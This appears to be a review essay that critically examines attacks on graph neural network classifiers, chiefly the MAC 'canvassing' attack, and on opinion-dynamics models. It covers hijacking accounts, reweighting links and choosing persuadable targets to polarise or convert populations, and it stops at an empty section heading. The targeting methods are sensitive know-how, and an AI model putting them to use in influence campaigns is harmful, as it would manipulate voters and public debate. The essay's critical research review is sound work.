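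## Converting a rival community: what the experiments show

Sharma and Singh tested MAC on five graphs, each with two communities. One is a network of political blogs, Cora-2 and Citeseer-2 come from citation networks, and CoauthorCS-2 comes from a network of co-authors. The fifth is synthetic, generated by a random process that links nodes more often within a community than between communities. The classifiers were a GCN and GraphSAGE, a GNN that takes a plain average over neighbours. Before the attack, the classifiers labelled 93% of the test nodes correctly on Cora-2 and 96–99% on the other graphs. The attackers had to convert 150 targets, and Sharma and Singh ran five trials of each test.

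| Graph | Attack | Changes for 150 conversions | Changes per conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political blogs, GCN | MAC | 311 | 2.1 |
| Political blogs, GCN | FGA | 5,673 | 37.8 |
| Political blogs, GCN | Nettack | 8,303 | 55.4 |
| Cora-2 | MAC | 1,098 | 7.3 |
| Cora-2 | FGA and Nettack | failed | – |
| Synthetic, GCN | MAC | 192 | 1.3 |
| Synthetic, GCN | MAC with attribute changes only | 171 | 1.1 |

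On the blogs, MAC converted about a quarter of one camp with a number of changes equal to less than 2% of the network's links. That is surprisingly few changes, because the average blog has far more links than the average paper in Cora, and the densest network in Wang and Gong's experiments was the hardest to attack. Yet a conversion took more than three times as many changes on Cora-2 as on the blogs. One likely reason is what the attackers could do with the blogs' attributes.

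### What are the blogs' attributes?

The original blog data have no attributes. Sharma and Singh write that the attributes they used for such graphs encode the label, which would make the test nearly circular, since an attacker could edit the label directly in the classifier's input. But their dataset summary lists 1,222 and 1,490 attributes for the two graphs without natural ones, exactly one per node. They also set $k$, the number of attributes that MAC changes at an influential convert, to 4 and 16. A label with two possible values would need at most two attributes, so MAC couldn't change four.

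The attributes are more likely an identity matrix. DeepRobust, the software library Sharma and Singh built MAC on, supplies one when a graph has no attributes. In this matrix, each node has one attribute of its own set to 1 and the rest set to 0. *Graph Structure Learning for Robust Graph Neural Networks* (2020) used an identity matrix for the blogs, and its GCN labelled 95.69% of them correctly, close to the 96% in MAC's tests.

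If so, each attribute only identifies one blog. Changing an attribute from 0 to 1 makes the attacker's blog count partly as another blog, which no blogger can do. This change can still be very effective because a GCN learns separate weights for each attribute. An attacker can take on the attributes of several blogs that the classifier strongly associates with the attacking side, and their effects add up.

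For example, suppose a target and its nine neighbours all have a value of 0.6, attackers have a value of −1, and a target's score is the average over itself and its neighbours. Converting this target takes seven links. But if each extra attribute lowers an attacker's value by 1, six attribute changes bring one attacker to −7, and one link from it then converts the target. Converting ten such targets with separate neighbourhoods would take 16 changes instead of 70. Rescaling every node's attributes to the same total would remove this advantage.

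Any attribute changes among the 311 changes to the blog graph therefore have no counterpart in a real campaign. The smallest attack on the synthetic graph consisted entirely of attribute changes.

### Which parts of the attack matter

The results on the synthetic graph also show that MAC doesn't always find the attack that needs the fewest changes. The full version can change attributes, links or both, so it could use any attack available to the attributes-only version, yet it needed 12% more changes. Choosing the conversion that needs the fewest changes at each step can leave the attackers in a worse position later.

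Sharma and Singh's tests of their marketing version show more fully what each component contributes. They used small networks from the film site Flixster and the review sites Epinions and Ciao, each with just over 1,000 users. Attributes record which films or products a user has rated, so changing one at least corresponds to something a person could do. The attack started with five to seven adopters of a product and aimed for 500. The table shows how many changes the attack needed as they added each component.

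| Version | Flixster, GCN | Flixster, GraphSAGE | Epinions, GCN | Epinions, GraphSAGE | Ciao, GCN | Ciao, GraphSAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ranking only | 1,012 | 625 | 5,893 | 859 | 2,620 | 972 |
| With search for each target's least budget | 797 | 506 | 3,235 | 831 | 4,231 | 878 |
| With ties broken by influence | 791 | 543 | 3,342 | 1,099 | 3,525 | 856 |
| With attribute changes at influential converts | 667 | 494 | 1,893 | 803 | 2,096 | 821 |

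The figures don't support Sharma and Singh's claim that every component of the attack helps in every scenario. Searching for the least budget increased the number of changes needed on Ciao with a GCN by 61%, and breaking ties by influence increased the number in three of the six cases. Only changing the attributes of converts helped every time, and only when the attack did so selectively. When it changed the attributes of every convert, it needed more changes in four of the six cases than when it left converts' attributes alone.

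The look-ahead influence therefore seems more useful for choosing which converts' attributes to change than for choosing whom to convert next. This fits the chain of three voters, where tie-breaking was never used.

The gain from selectivity also depends on tuning. Sharma and Singh searched for the best influence threshold and the best $k$ separately for each network and classifier. An attacker who has the classifier can run the same search before making any real changes, but the competing attacks don't have these two settings.

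### Who does the converting

In the MAC experiments, some conversions came at the end of chains up to six steps long. An initial attacker helped convert one voter, who helped convert the next, and so on. In the marketing version, chains on Flixster reached about 30 steps.

These lengths probably overstate how much the attack depends on chains. The marketing version places each convert one step after the latest convert who gave them a new link. Someone with nine new links from initial adopters and one from a fifth-step convert would therefore count as a sixth-step conversion, even if the nine links had nearly all the influence. Still, conversions beyond the first step made up a sizeable share of the total on all three networks.

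Nodes on the attackers' side with few links and large margins did most of the converting. Having few links helps because a GCN gives more weight to neighbours with fewer links. Counting self-links, an attacker with three links has four times as much weight at a given target as one with 48.

An attacker loses some of this advantage with each link it adds. If it starts with two links and adds 16, its weight at each neighbour falls to a third of what it was. Attackers can gain more influence by recruiting new voters that have few links, which helps explain why chains form.

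The attack may be partly responsible for the large margins. Sharma and Singh measured each node's margin when it contributed a change, and by then the attack had often edited that node's attributes to strengthen its position. In the marketing version, the changes came only from nodes with the highest possible margins.

MAC also succeeded with fewer than five initial attackers. Watching a campaign's known supporters may therefore not be enough to stop it, since most of the later changes can come from converts. This result depends heavily on the assumption that attackers can direct the links and attributes of anyone whose predicted label has changed, whatever that person thinks.

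### Converts that change back

Sharma and Singh continued the attack well past 150 conversions on the political blogs and found that some converted blogs returned to their old label. MAC had to convert these again, sometimes repeatedly, and some never stayed converted. The effort required rose steeply, and the attack stopped spreading.

This happens because a new link affects the voters at both ends, even though every change is meant to push voters towards the same side. In the earlier chain, linking an attacker to voter $a$ lowered $a$'s score to −0.067. Suppose the attackers then link $a$ to another rival, whose value is 0.9, to influence that rival. The link lowers the rival's score, but it also adds 0.9 to the values averaged at $a$, whose score rises to 0.175, making that voter a rival again.

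Nodes converted earlier can also change back without receiving any new links. This can happen when an attacker that was keeping a node converted links to many other targets, because the GCN then gives that attacker less weight at the converted node.

MAC is especially vulnerable to both problems because it makes only as many changes as each conversion needs. A target can therefore end up barely past the decision point, where a small shift reverses its label. Making a few extra changes per target would give converts a safety margin but make the initial attack larger. The attribute changes at influential converts already provide some of this margin, since they push those converts further from the decision point.

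Sharma and Singh tried avoiding changes that might cause reversals, but this didn't solve the problem. They suspect that the indirect effects of many local changes are bound to appear eventually.

Reversals are probably not the only reason so many changes are needed. MAC starts with the easiest targets, so the ones left after 150 conversions are likely to have more links or larger margins. The marketing experiments also suggest this. With a GCN, reaching 500 adopters took 1,893 changes on the small Epinions network, where 500 is almost half of all users, and 287 on a larger network, where it is 3%. Sharma and Singh attribute the smaller number of changes to the larger network's density, which they think lets adoption spread faster. But a marketer who needs only 3% of users can also be much more selective about which ones to target.

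### How the comparison treats the other attacks

On the blogs, MAC used 95% fewer changes than FGA and 96% fewer than Nettack. Sharma and Singh calculated the figures for these two single-step attacks by running each on the targets MAC had chosen, one at a time, and adding up the budgets.

This puts FGA and Nettack at a serious disadvantage. MAC chose each target because converting it took few changes at that point in its own attack, after earlier conversions had shifted the scores around it. FGA and Nettack did not benefit from earlier conversions. The sum also counts their changes separately for every target, even where the same changes would have converted several, as in the hub example.

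Nettack's total also looks suspicious because Zügner and colleagues' direct attacks on the blogs nearly always succeeded with a budget of about 29 changes for an average blog. Nettack's average of 55 here suggests that MAC's targets were unusually hard for it or that the canvassing set-up restricted it, for example by leaving it few attackers to link from.

A fairer comparison would let each method choose its own targets and use its converts. The marketing experiments come closer to this. Their competitors included GradArgmax, which ranks changes by gradient and attacks the targets with the lowest loss first, and MiBTack, the attack from *Minimum Topology Attacks for Graph Neural Networks*. Sharma and Singh adapted both to change attributes as well as links. GradArgmax's results are identical to those of the "gradient ranking only" version in the ablation, so it probably used converts as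 the full attack did.

The full attack needed 7–33% fewer changes than the better of these two competitors on the small networks, and 19–64% fewer on larger versions of the same networks. These improvements are respectable but far below 95%. Much of MAC's apparent advantage on the blogs may therefore come from being allowed to convert nodes at all, which any gradient-based attack could do, rather than from how it chooses targets.

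The small marketing networks also make attacks easier in general, because Sharma and Singh built them from the users with the fewest links. In the original tests, three of the five graphs consist of research papers or their authors. Changing a paper's predicted subject tests the algorithm, but it's weak evidence about elections, because papers don't form links to persuade each other, and a paper's actual subject doesn't change when someone edits its neighbours' keywords.

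### What fair comparisons do to rankings

In *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026) retested seven attacks on single nodes under the same conditions, using more than 453,000 training runs. The attacks included Nettack, FGA, PRBCD and a deliberately simple baseline. They tuned the victim classifiers separately for each random split of the data, as an operator would, and allowed one to five changes per target. Most earlier studies picked targets as Nettack did, by margin and at random, and the benchmark added ten targets with the most links and ten with the fewest.

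The ranking of the attacks depended heavily on the graph. On three citation networks where linked papers tend to share labels, Nettack had the best average rank of the seven attacks, 1.64. On two networks of Wikipedia pages where linked pages often have different labels, Nettack's average rank was 5.48, and FGA had the best, 1.92, compared with 3.10 on the citation networks. With one link change on Squirrel, one of the Wikipedia networks, Nettack misled a GCN on 1.87% of targets, while PRBCD misled it on 69.87%.

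The political blogs are strongly homophilous, so these results suggest that Nettack should beat FGA on them. But Nettack needed 46% more changes than FGA in Sharma and Singh's comparison, and Chen and colleagues had also found FGA stronger. If the ranking of two well-known attacks can change between studies, an eighteenfold advantage in a single set-up does not reliably show how much better MAC is.

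The choice of target mattered just as much. On the citation networks, the attacks made undefended classifiers mislabel only 5–28% of the nodes with the most links. Ngo and colleagues conclude that evaluations that neglect such nodes overstate how fragile GNNs are. The resistance of these nodes is a smaller problem for a campaign that can choose any 150 voters to convert, because it can avoid the well-connected ones.

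Tuning the attacked classifier also changed the results. For one combination of attack and GNN, the share of misled targets differed by an average of 15 percentage points between tuned and untuned classifiers.

The simple baseline, L¹D-RND, chooses which links to change using nodes' link counts and attributes, without gradients or a surrogate. Against undefended classifiers on the citation networks, it was the worst of the seven attacks. Against defended ones, it had the highest success rate in 19 of 45 evasion settings and 18 of 45 poisoning settings, ahead of attacks that take far more computation. An attack that beats other elaborate attacks may therefore still do worse than a simple one once the classifier has a defence.

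Sharma and Singh included two crude rules in the marketing experiments. One attacked targets with the fewest links first and chose attackers at random. On the small Flixster network with a GCN, it needed 2,551 changes to reach 500 adopters, almost four times as many as the full attack. But the area under its curve, which adds up the changes needed to reach every smaller number of adopters, was only 7% larger. Most of the extra changes must have come near the end, so a campaign with a modest goal could have done nearly as well with the crude rule. In the other five cases, the rule needed far more changes throughout.

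Sharma and Singh did not test MAC against any defence and left that to later work. The benchmark suggests that a defence could change the results considerably. The most effective defence on the citation networks was GNNGuard, which reduces the influence of links between dissimilar nodes. With one change per target on Cora, the six attacks other than the baseline caused an ordinary GCN to misclassify 26–32% of targets, but caused GNNGuard to misclassify only 7–8%.

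A defence that removes links between nodes with dissimilar attributes might remove many of MAC's links, because they join attackers to members of the rival camp. The attackers could respond by choosing attributes that make the two ends of a link look alike, though those may not be the attributes that convert the target. The blogs would be a poor test of this, because an identity matrix stands in for their attributes and makes every pair of blogs equally dissimilar. *Graph Structure Learning for Robust Graph Neural Networks* left two defences out of its blog experiments because they need real attributes to compare.

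## Attacks on models of opinion change

MAC changes a classifier's predictions about voters, using the classifier as a stand-in for the voters. A mostly separate line of research attacks mathematical models of how people form opinions. In these models, each node's value is a person's opinion, which the person updates by simple rules based on their neighbours. Some attackers want one side to win, as a canvassing campaign does, but most want to divide people, which often requires very different choices.

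### Copying a random neighbour

In the voter model, each person holds one of two opinions, +1 or −1, and repeatedly copies the opinion of a random neighbour. Chiyomaru and Takemoto (2022), in *Adversarial attacks on voter model dynamics in complex networks*, attacked this model without adding or removing any links. The chance that person $i$ switches in the next step is

$$p_i = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{x_i}{\sum_h A_{ih}} \sum_j A_{ij}\,x_j\right)$$

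where $x_i$ is the person's current opinion and $A_{ij}$ is the weight of $j$'s influence on $i$, which is 1 for every link before the attack. Everyone also has a link to themselves, so people sometimes keep their opinion. The formula gives the weighted share of these links that lead to someone who disagrees with $i$.

In each step, the attacker adjusts the weights of the existing links between people to

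$$A^{\text{adv}}_{ij}(t) = A_{ij} + \epsilon\, x^*_i\, x_j(t)$$

where $x^*_i$ is the opinion that the attacker wants $i$ to hold. A neighbour who currently holds that opinion gains a little influence over $i$, and a neighbour who doesn't loses a little. Chiyomaru and Takemoto adapted this rule from a standard attack on neural networks, the fast gradient sign method. They computed how each weight affects the expected match between people's next opinions and the wanted ones, then kept only the sign of the effect.

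For example, suppose someone with opinion +1 has six neighbours, four who agree and two who hold the attacker's opinion of −1. The chance of switching is 2/7, or 28.6%. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, it rises to 28.9%.

These tiny changes are enough to reverse the outcome. Chiyomaru and Takemoto generated three kinds of network with 1,000 people and an average of six links per person, and gave 80% of them the opinion +1. At $\epsilon = 0.01$, nearly everyone ended up with −1 in all three kinds. Random changes of the same size had no effect. An $\epsilon$ below 0.01 was also enough in four real social networks with 2,000 to 12,645 members.

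The attack works because a small bias adds up over many steps. Suppose that $N$ people can all copy one another and update one at a time. Each change of opinion is then about $r = (1+\epsilon)/(1-\epsilon)$ times as likely to favour the attacker as to go the other way, and an 80% majority wins with probability

$$\frac{r^{0.8N}-1}{r^{N}-1}$$

With 1,000 people, the majority's chance of winning is 80% without an attack, 44% at $\epsilon = 0.002$ and 2% at $\epsilon = 0.01$. With 100 people, the majority still has a 62% chance at $\epsilon = 0.01$. Random variation can outweigh the bias in a small group, but it mostly cancels out in a large one. This fits Chiyomaru and Takemoto's finding that larger networks were much easier to attack.

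They also found denser networks somewhat easier to attack, whereas density protected the classifier in Wang and Gong's experiments. The difference probably comes from the attackers' budgets. Wang and Gong's attacker could change at most 20 links per target, while this attacker adjusts every link in the network and so has more to adjust in a denser one. One of the four real networks was the Facebook graph that Wang and Gong used. Each change there is hard to notice, but at $\epsilon = 0.01$ the changes add up to the weight of about 1,765 links in every step.

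The attacker also has to know everyone's current opinion and control how much influence each neighbour has. Chiyomaru and Takemoto suggest controlling influence by changing how often posts appear in people's timelines, which a platform could do but an outside campaign couldn't. The attack also needs existing supporters to amplify, since people whose neighbours all share their opinion can't switch, however much influence each neighbour has.

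### Averaging with a fixed view

The voter model always ends in agreement in a finite connected network, so it can't describe lasting division. The Friedkin-Johnsen model, which the sociologist Noah Friedkin and the mathematician Eugene Johnsen proposed in 1990, can. Each person $i$ has an innate view $s_i$ between 0 and 1, which never changes, and an expressed opinion $z_i$, which starts at $s_i$. In every round, people average their innate view with their neighbours' expressed opinions:

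$$z_i(t+1) = \frac{s_i + \sum_j w_{ij}\,z_j(t)}{1 + \sum_j w_{ij}}$$

where $w_{ij}$ is the weight of the link between $i$ and $j$. Once the opinions settle, multiplying out this equation gives $(I+L)z = s$, so

$$z = (I+L)^{-1}s$$

$L$ is the graph's Laplacian, which has each person's total link weight on the diagonal and $-w_{ij}$ elsewhere. As in LinLBP, each node's final value combines its own starting value with its neighbours' final values.

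Studies of this model measure division in two ways:

$$P(z) = \sum_i (z_i - \bar{z})^2, \qquad D(z) = \sum_{(i,j)} w_{ij}\,(z_i - z_j)^2$$

Polarisation $P$ is the number of people multiplied by the variance of their opinions around the average opinion $\bar{z}$. Disagreement $D$ compares only the opinions of linked people.

Suppose two people with innate views 0 and 1 share a link of weight 1. Their opinions settle at 1/3 and 2/3, since 1/3 is the average of 0 and 2/3, and 2/3 is the average of 1 and 1/3. Polarisation falls from 1/2 to $2 \times (1/6)^2 = 1/18$, and disagreement falls from 1 to 1/9. The average opinion remains 1/2.

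Two camps of 50 people also settle at 1/3 and 2/3 if each member is linked to everyone in their own camp and to one person in the other, because neighbours who already agree with someone don't move them. Polarisation falls from 25 to 2.8, and only 50 of the 2,500 links join people who disagree.

Low disagreement can therefore hide a deep split. Yi and Patterson (2019), in *Disagreement and Polarization in Two-Party Social Networks*, warn that reducing disagreement alone may produce agreement within each community and a wide gap between them. Some studies add disagreement and polarisation together, but Rácz and Rigobon (2022), in *Towards Consensus*, object that polarisation grows with the number of people and disagreement with the number of links, so disagreement dominates the sum in dense networks. The sum can also hide rising polarisation. According to the survey *Opinion Dynamics* (2025),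 algorithms that recommend new links can increase polarisation but never increase the sum.

### Taking over a few accounts

Chen and Rácz (2020), in *Network disruption*, studied an attacker who takes over at most $k$ accounts and changes their innate views to maximise polarisation or disagreement. They were partly responding to a 2018 breach that exposed nearly 50 million Facebook accounts to takeover.

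They proved that the attacker should set every view it changes to 0 or 1. If everyone else's innate view stays the same, both measures are upward-curving functions of the one that changes, so the maximum is at one end of the range. They also proved limits on the damage:

$$P' \leq P + 3k, \qquad D' \leq D + 8\,d_{\max}\,k$$

where $P'$ and $D'$ are the values after the attack and $d_{\max}$ is the largest total link weight of any person.

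The proof relies on the fact that changing one person's innate view shifts the total of everyone's expressed opinions by the same amount, wherever that person is in the network. Most of the shift stays with the person if they are obscure, but it spreads over many people if they are popular. Since no innate view can change by more than 1, taking over $k$ accounts shifts the total by at most $k$.

The best accounts to take over are hard to find, partly because takeovers can reinforce each other. Suppose two people are linked and each has an innate view of 1/2. Setting one view to 0 raises polarisation from 0 to 1/72. Setting the other to 1 as well raises it to 1/18, so the second takeover adds three times as much as the first. An attacker who evaluates accounts one at a time can miss such combinations, as with the links to the hub in the earlier example.

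Chen and Rácz nevertheless found that simple methods worked well. Their greedy attack repeatedly takes over whichever account would most increase the chosen measure. They tested it on a Twitter network of 548 people who discussed a Delhi election and a Reddit network of 553 users of a politics forum.

| Network | Measure | Before | 20 accounts | 100 accounts | 200 accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
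| Twitter | Polarisation | 0.29 | 2.34 | 6.70 | 15.05 |
| Twitter | Disagreement | 0.48 | 2.12 | 6.81 | 11.20 |
| Reddit | Polarisation | 0.07 | 0.72 | 0.98 | 1.09 |
| Reddit | Disagreement | 0.09 | 1.14 | 2.88 | 4.09 |

Taking over people whose views were closest to the average, and choosing the better extreme for each, was often almost as effective. An attacker can choose these people without knowing the network.

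With 20 accounts, or 3.6% of the network, polarisation on Twitter rose to eight times its original level, which was very low. The standard deviation of expressed opinions rose only from 0.02 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. The theorem allowed polarisation to increase by up to 60, but it increased by about 2.

Much of that increase may also come from the hijacked accounts themselves. The average innate view on Twitter was about 0.6. If an account's only neighbour stays at 0.6 and the attacker sets the account's innate view to 0, its expressed opinion settles at 0.3. This adds about 0.09 to polarisation even if nobody else changes their mind, so 20 such accounts would add 1.8. Chen and Rácz removed three Reddit users without links because an attacker could have raised polarisation through them without influencing anyone. The same concern applies less strongly to users with very few links.

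### Nudging everyone a little

*Adversarial Perturbations of Opinion Dynamics in Networks* (Gaitonde, Kleinberg and Tardos, 2020) studies an attacker who can reach everyone, for instance through advertising or fake news. Everyone starts with the same innate view, set to 0, and the attacker can change all the views as long as the squared changes add up to at most $R^2$.

The best attack depends on which patterns of opinion survive the averaging. Any pattern is a mixture of the Laplacian's eigenvectors, and the averaging shrinks an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\lambda$ to $1/(1+\lambda)$ of its size. If the attacker spends the whole budget on that eigenvector, the resulting disagreement is

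$$\frac{\lambda}{(1+\lambda)^2}\,R^2$$

The disagreement is at most $R^2/4$, reached at $\lambda = 1$. Patterns with large eigenvalues give neighbours opposing opinions, but averaging removes most of the difference. Averaging weakens patterns with small eigenvalues much less, but they cause little disagreement because few links connect nodes with opposing opinions.

For the sum of polarisation and disagreement, the most damaging pattern is always the one with the smallest non-zero eigenvalue, $\lambda_2$, and the maximum is $R^2/(1+\lambda_2)$. In the two-person example, $\lambda_2 = 2$. The innate views of 0 and 1 are each 1/2 from the average, so $R^2 = 1/2$ and the formula gives 1/6, which matches the sum of 1/18 and 1/9.

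This pattern usually follows the boundary between communities. In the example with two camps of 50, raising the views of one camp and lowering those of the other has $\lambda = 2$, so a third of each nudge remains. A pattern that divides each camp internally in the same way has $\lambda = 50$, so only 1/51 remains. The same budget therefore produces 289 times as much polarisation when the attacker follows the existing boundary as when the attacker divides each camp internally. For a given total link weight, the most resistant network spreads the weight evenly over all pairs of people, since it then has no weakly connected communities.

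Gaitonde and colleagues also considered repeated cycles, such as elections, in which people's final opinions become their innate views for the next round. If the cycles continue forever, the pattern that causes the most total disagreement is again the one for $\lambda_2$, because a divide between communities lasts longer than one between neighbours, which soon fades.

They also tightened Chen and Rácz's limit on disagreement. The new limit implies that taking over $k$ of $n$ accounts adds at most $k/4 + \sqrt{kn}/2$ to disagreement. For 20 accounts in the Twitter network, this is about 57, while the old limit was over 2,000 if every link has weight 1. The greedy attack added only 1.64.

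A defender in this model can make some people harder to influence, for example through media literacy programmes, but has limited protection to distribute. Convex programming, a standard method for problems in which every local optimum is also a global one, finds the best distribution efficiently. The defence is harder if people form opinions online but argue with colleagues and neighbours offline. Online discussion then doesn't necessarily bring the opinions of people who meet in person closer together. This usually helps the attacker, though Gaitonde and colleagues found exceptions.

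### Attacking without knowing anyone's opinion

Links are often public, but opinions are harder to find out. In *Adversaries with Limited Information in the Friedkin–Johnsen Model*, Tu, Neumann and Gionis (2023) asked how much damage an attacker who knows only the network can do. Their attacker "radicalises" $k$ people by setting their innate views to 1. It chooses the $k$ people who would cause the most disagreement or polarisation if everyone else's innate view were 0.

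Tu and colleagues proved that maximising disagreement is NP-hard, which settled a question Chen and Rácz had left open. They also proved that if opinions start close together and a few technical conditions hold, an attacker who knows only the network can achieve at least a fixed fraction of the best result possible with full information. If the attacker radicalises 10% of the people, that guaranteed fraction is only about half of one percent.

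The attack did far better than that in practice. On one test network, the 1,222 political blogs, radicalising 10% of the blogs raised disagreement by 656%, compared with 664% for the best attack that knew every opinion. Choosing blogs at random raised it by 217%, and choosing those with the most links raised it by only 75%.

Popular blogs are poor choices because they shift many people's opinions only slightly. Both measures square the differences between opinions, so a large shift in a few people counts for more. In five larger networks, radicalising the 1% of people with the most links changed disagreement by between −3% and +2%.

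Tu and colleagues invented the opinions in the blog experiment because the data record only each blog's side. They drew innate opinions around 0.1 for one side and 0.3 for the other, so both started far from the radical opinion of 1. The typical difference between linked blogs rose from about 0.01 to 0.04, which is still small.

In the larger networks, knowing everyone's opinions made the attack at most 1.4 times as effective. The gap was widest in a Twitter sample whose users held very different opinions, where disagreement rose by 5.3% without this knowledge and 7.4% with it. This makes sense because an attacker who assumes that everyone agrees will make worse choices when they don't. The attack was also much weaker when the average opinion was above about 0.8, since most people were already close to the radical position.

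### Pushing opinions to chosen users

*Opinion Control under Adversarial Network Perturbation* (Li, Chen and Zhao, 2023) studies an attacker with a goal closer to conversion, which is to maximize the sum of all expressed opinions. The attacker controls up to $m$ existing users, each of whom can push opinions to up to $k$ target users, for example through private messages or a recommendation system.

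This version of the model gives person $i$ a stubbornness $\alpha_i$ between 0 and 1:

$$z_i(t+1) = \alpha_i s_i + (1-\alpha_i)\sum_j W_{ij}\,z_j(t)$$

The weights $W_{ij}$ for each person add up to 1, and influence need not be mutual. The average expressed opinion can therefore differ from the average innate view, which makes careful targeting worthwhile. Each attacker who reaches a target gets a share $p$ of that person's attention, and the person's other neighbours lose influence in proportion.

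If $p$ is small, attacker $u$ raises the total by about $p$ times

$$c_1(v)\left(z_u - c_2(v)\right)$$

by reaching target $v$. Here $c_1(v)$ is high if $v$ is easily persuaded and influences many others, $z_u$ is the attacker's expressed opinion before the attack, and $c_2(v)$ is the average opinion of $v$'s neighbours. The best attackers are therefore the users with the most extreme opinions on the desired side. The best targets are persuadable, influential people whose neighbours hold the opposite view. A canvassing campaign might well choose similar people.

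Li and colleagues model the contest between attacker and defender as a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits to a plan and the other then responds. The defender moves first, spending a limited budget to lower people's innate views, knowing that the attacker will respond as effectively as possible.

An experiment on the same Facebook graph that Wang and Gong used compared the new defence with an earlier method that ignores attackers. Six attackers could each reach 100 people, with $p = 0.15$. After the earlier method had used a large budget, the attack raised the total opinion by 200%. With the new defence, the increase was negligible.

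The 200% figure is less surprising given that the defender had already lowered the total, so the attack started from a small base. The earlier method also probably concentrates its budget on the most influential people, which leaves others with extreme opinions for the attacker to use. The formula ranks targets in nearly the same order for attackers with similar opinions, so all six attackers may choose mostly the same hundred people. They would then take up 90% of those people's attention, which is a substantial intervention. The users' innate views, stubbornness and influence on each other were also randomly generated.

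### Converting a camp or dividing a population

An attacker may need different targets to convert people than to polarise them, even in a very small network. Suppose the hub and three leaves from the earlier example all have an innate view of 0.4. A person counts as converted if their expressed opinion ends above 0.5. The attacker can take over one account in the Friedkin-Johnsen model and set its innate view to 1.

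| Account taken over | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ | $d$ | Average | Converted | Polarisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| Hub $a$ | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 4 | 0.011 |
| Leaf $b$ | 0.52 | 0.76 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.55 | 2 | 0.061 |

Taking over the hub is better for an attacker who wants conversions, because the shift spreads widely enough to push everyone past 0.5. A leaf is better for polarisation, because taking it over moves one person far from the others. If the attacker cares only about the average, either works.

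*Rewiring the Majority* (2026) studies how changes to links can control the median opinion in the same model. This goal is closer to conversion than raising the average is. The median is above 0.5 only if at least half of the people are at or above 0.5, whereas the average can rise without anyone crossing 0.5 if people who already agree become more extreme.

Successful conversion can even reduce polarisation. If a share $p$ of a population holds one of two views, coded as 0 and 1, the variance is $p(1-p)$, which falls from 0.25 at an even split to 0 at full agreement. MAC converted about a quarter of one camp of political blogs. If the blogs' real views changed along with their labels, the same conversion in two equal camps would change the split to 62.5:37.5 and lower the variance to 0.234.

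The effect on polarisation depends on which side is larger at the start. If the attackers' side has 25% of the population, converting people to it raises polarisation until the sides are equal and lowers it after that. Chiyomaru and Takemoto's attacker starts with 20%, which gives a variance of 0.16. The population has to pass through an even split, where the variance is 0.25, to reach full agreement.

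The links that a canvassing attack adds between camps also reduce polarisation in the Friedkin-Johnsen model. If every member of two camps of 50 has two links to the other side instead of one, the camps settle at 0.4 and 0.6 instead of 1/3 and 2/3, and polarisation falls from 2.8 to 1. Rácz and Rigobon recommend adding links between people who disagree for this reason. Yi and Patterson also treat conversion as a remedy. One of their problems is to choose up to $k$ people on one side and flip their preferences to minimise a weighted sum of disagreement and polarisation.

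Some of Chen and Rácz's experiments show the same effect by accident. They generated a network with two camps that leaned in opposite directions, then took over random accounts and set each one to a random extreme. This lowered polarisation and disagreement, probably because about half of those accounts moved towards the other camp's position. An attacker who wants to divide such a network has to push people further towards the side they already lean towards.

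However, two campaigns that each try to convert the other's supporters don't necessarily cancel out. In tests on Reddit, Twitter and the political blogs, *Opinion Dynamics with Multiple Adversaries* (2025) found that competition between several attackers often increased disagreement across the network.

All the Friedkin-Johnsen results assume that people always move towards their neighbours' opinions. Rácz and Rigobon acknowledge that contact with very different views may have no effect on real people or may strengthen their original position. If so, links between the camps might convert fewer people than the model predicts and could increase polarisation instead of reducing it.

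## Whether a changed label means a changed mind

An attack on a classifier only has to change a prediction, so unlike an opinion model, it needs no assumption about how people respond to their neighbours. Sharma and Singh nevertheless present MAC as a way to canvass voters, using a GNN to represent the electorate. In their marketing version, the classifier determines who has adopted the product, so the attack can reach 500 "adopters" even if nobody buys it.

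### Three effects of a changed label

Suppose an attacker adds links to a voter's account, and a classifier changes the voter's label from rival to supporter. The simplest possibility is mislabelling, where the classifier is now wrong and the voter's views have not changed. The studies of attacks on fraud detectors, citation networks and political blogs all measured mislabelling. Mislabelling is what a fraudster wants, but by itself it does not help a canvassing campaign. MAC's attackers train the classifier themselves, so a wrong label misleads only them. If they reminded 150 mislabelled voters to vote, they would be helping the other side.

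The label can also lead to different treatment if somebody acts on it. A platform might leave a fraudulent account open, or a rival party might stop contacting its own supporters because its software lists them as opponents. For this to happen, the classifier that the platform or party uses has to make the mistake, so an attack planned on a stand-in model has to transfer to that classifier. Different treatment can matter even if the person's opinions never change, because some supporters may not vote if their party stops contacting them.

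Finally, the voter may see new posts through the new links and be persuaded by them. This doesn't involve the classifier, so a voter could be persuaded without being relabeled, and vice versa.

On X or Instagram, people see posts from the accounts they follow, not from the accounts that follow them. An attacker can usually follow a target without asking, and a classifier that ignores the direction of links will count this as a new link between them. The target's label may then change even though nothing new has appeared in the target's feed.

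### Why good predictions don't show what a new link would do

People tend to agree with their friends partly because friends influence each other and partly because people choose friends who already agree with them. Either process makes links useful for predicting opinions, but only influence gives an attacker a reason to add links.

For example, suppose two camps are equal in size, opinions never change, and each of a person's friends independently has a 90% chance of being from the same camp. For someone with $c$ conservative friends and $l$ liberal ones, the odds of being conservative are

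$$\frac{P(\text{conservative})}{P(\text{liberal})} = 9^{\,c-l}$$

A person with four liberal friends and one conservative friend therefore has a 99.9% probability of being liberal. If an attacker adds four links to conservatives, the formula gives a 90% probability that the person is conservative. But the person is as likely to be liberal as before, because the attacker chose those four links. The formula's conclusion would be sensible if the person had chosen all nine friends.

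Now suppose the friendships came first and people adopted their friends' views. The links and opinions could look much the same, and a classifier trained on them could learn the same rule and be just as accurate. But here the four new friends might change the person's mind. An attacker therefore can't infer from high accuracy on existing links whether the friendships or the views came first.

In the notation of causal inference, the classifier estimates $P(y \mid A)$, the probability of an opinion $y$ among people who have the links $A$, but the campaign needs $P(y \mid \text{do}(A))$, the probability of that opinion if somebody gives people those links. A single snapshot of a network generally isn't enough to infer the second from the first. Even a record of links over time can mislead, because someone who accepts a friend request from a conservative may already have been becoming more conservative.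 The most direct way to separate influence from choice is to assign new links or posts at random and measure opinions afterwards.

The same problem affects attributes. A person's listed interests may predict their vote very well, but editing the list doesn't change the vote.

### Simulated users and a few manipulators

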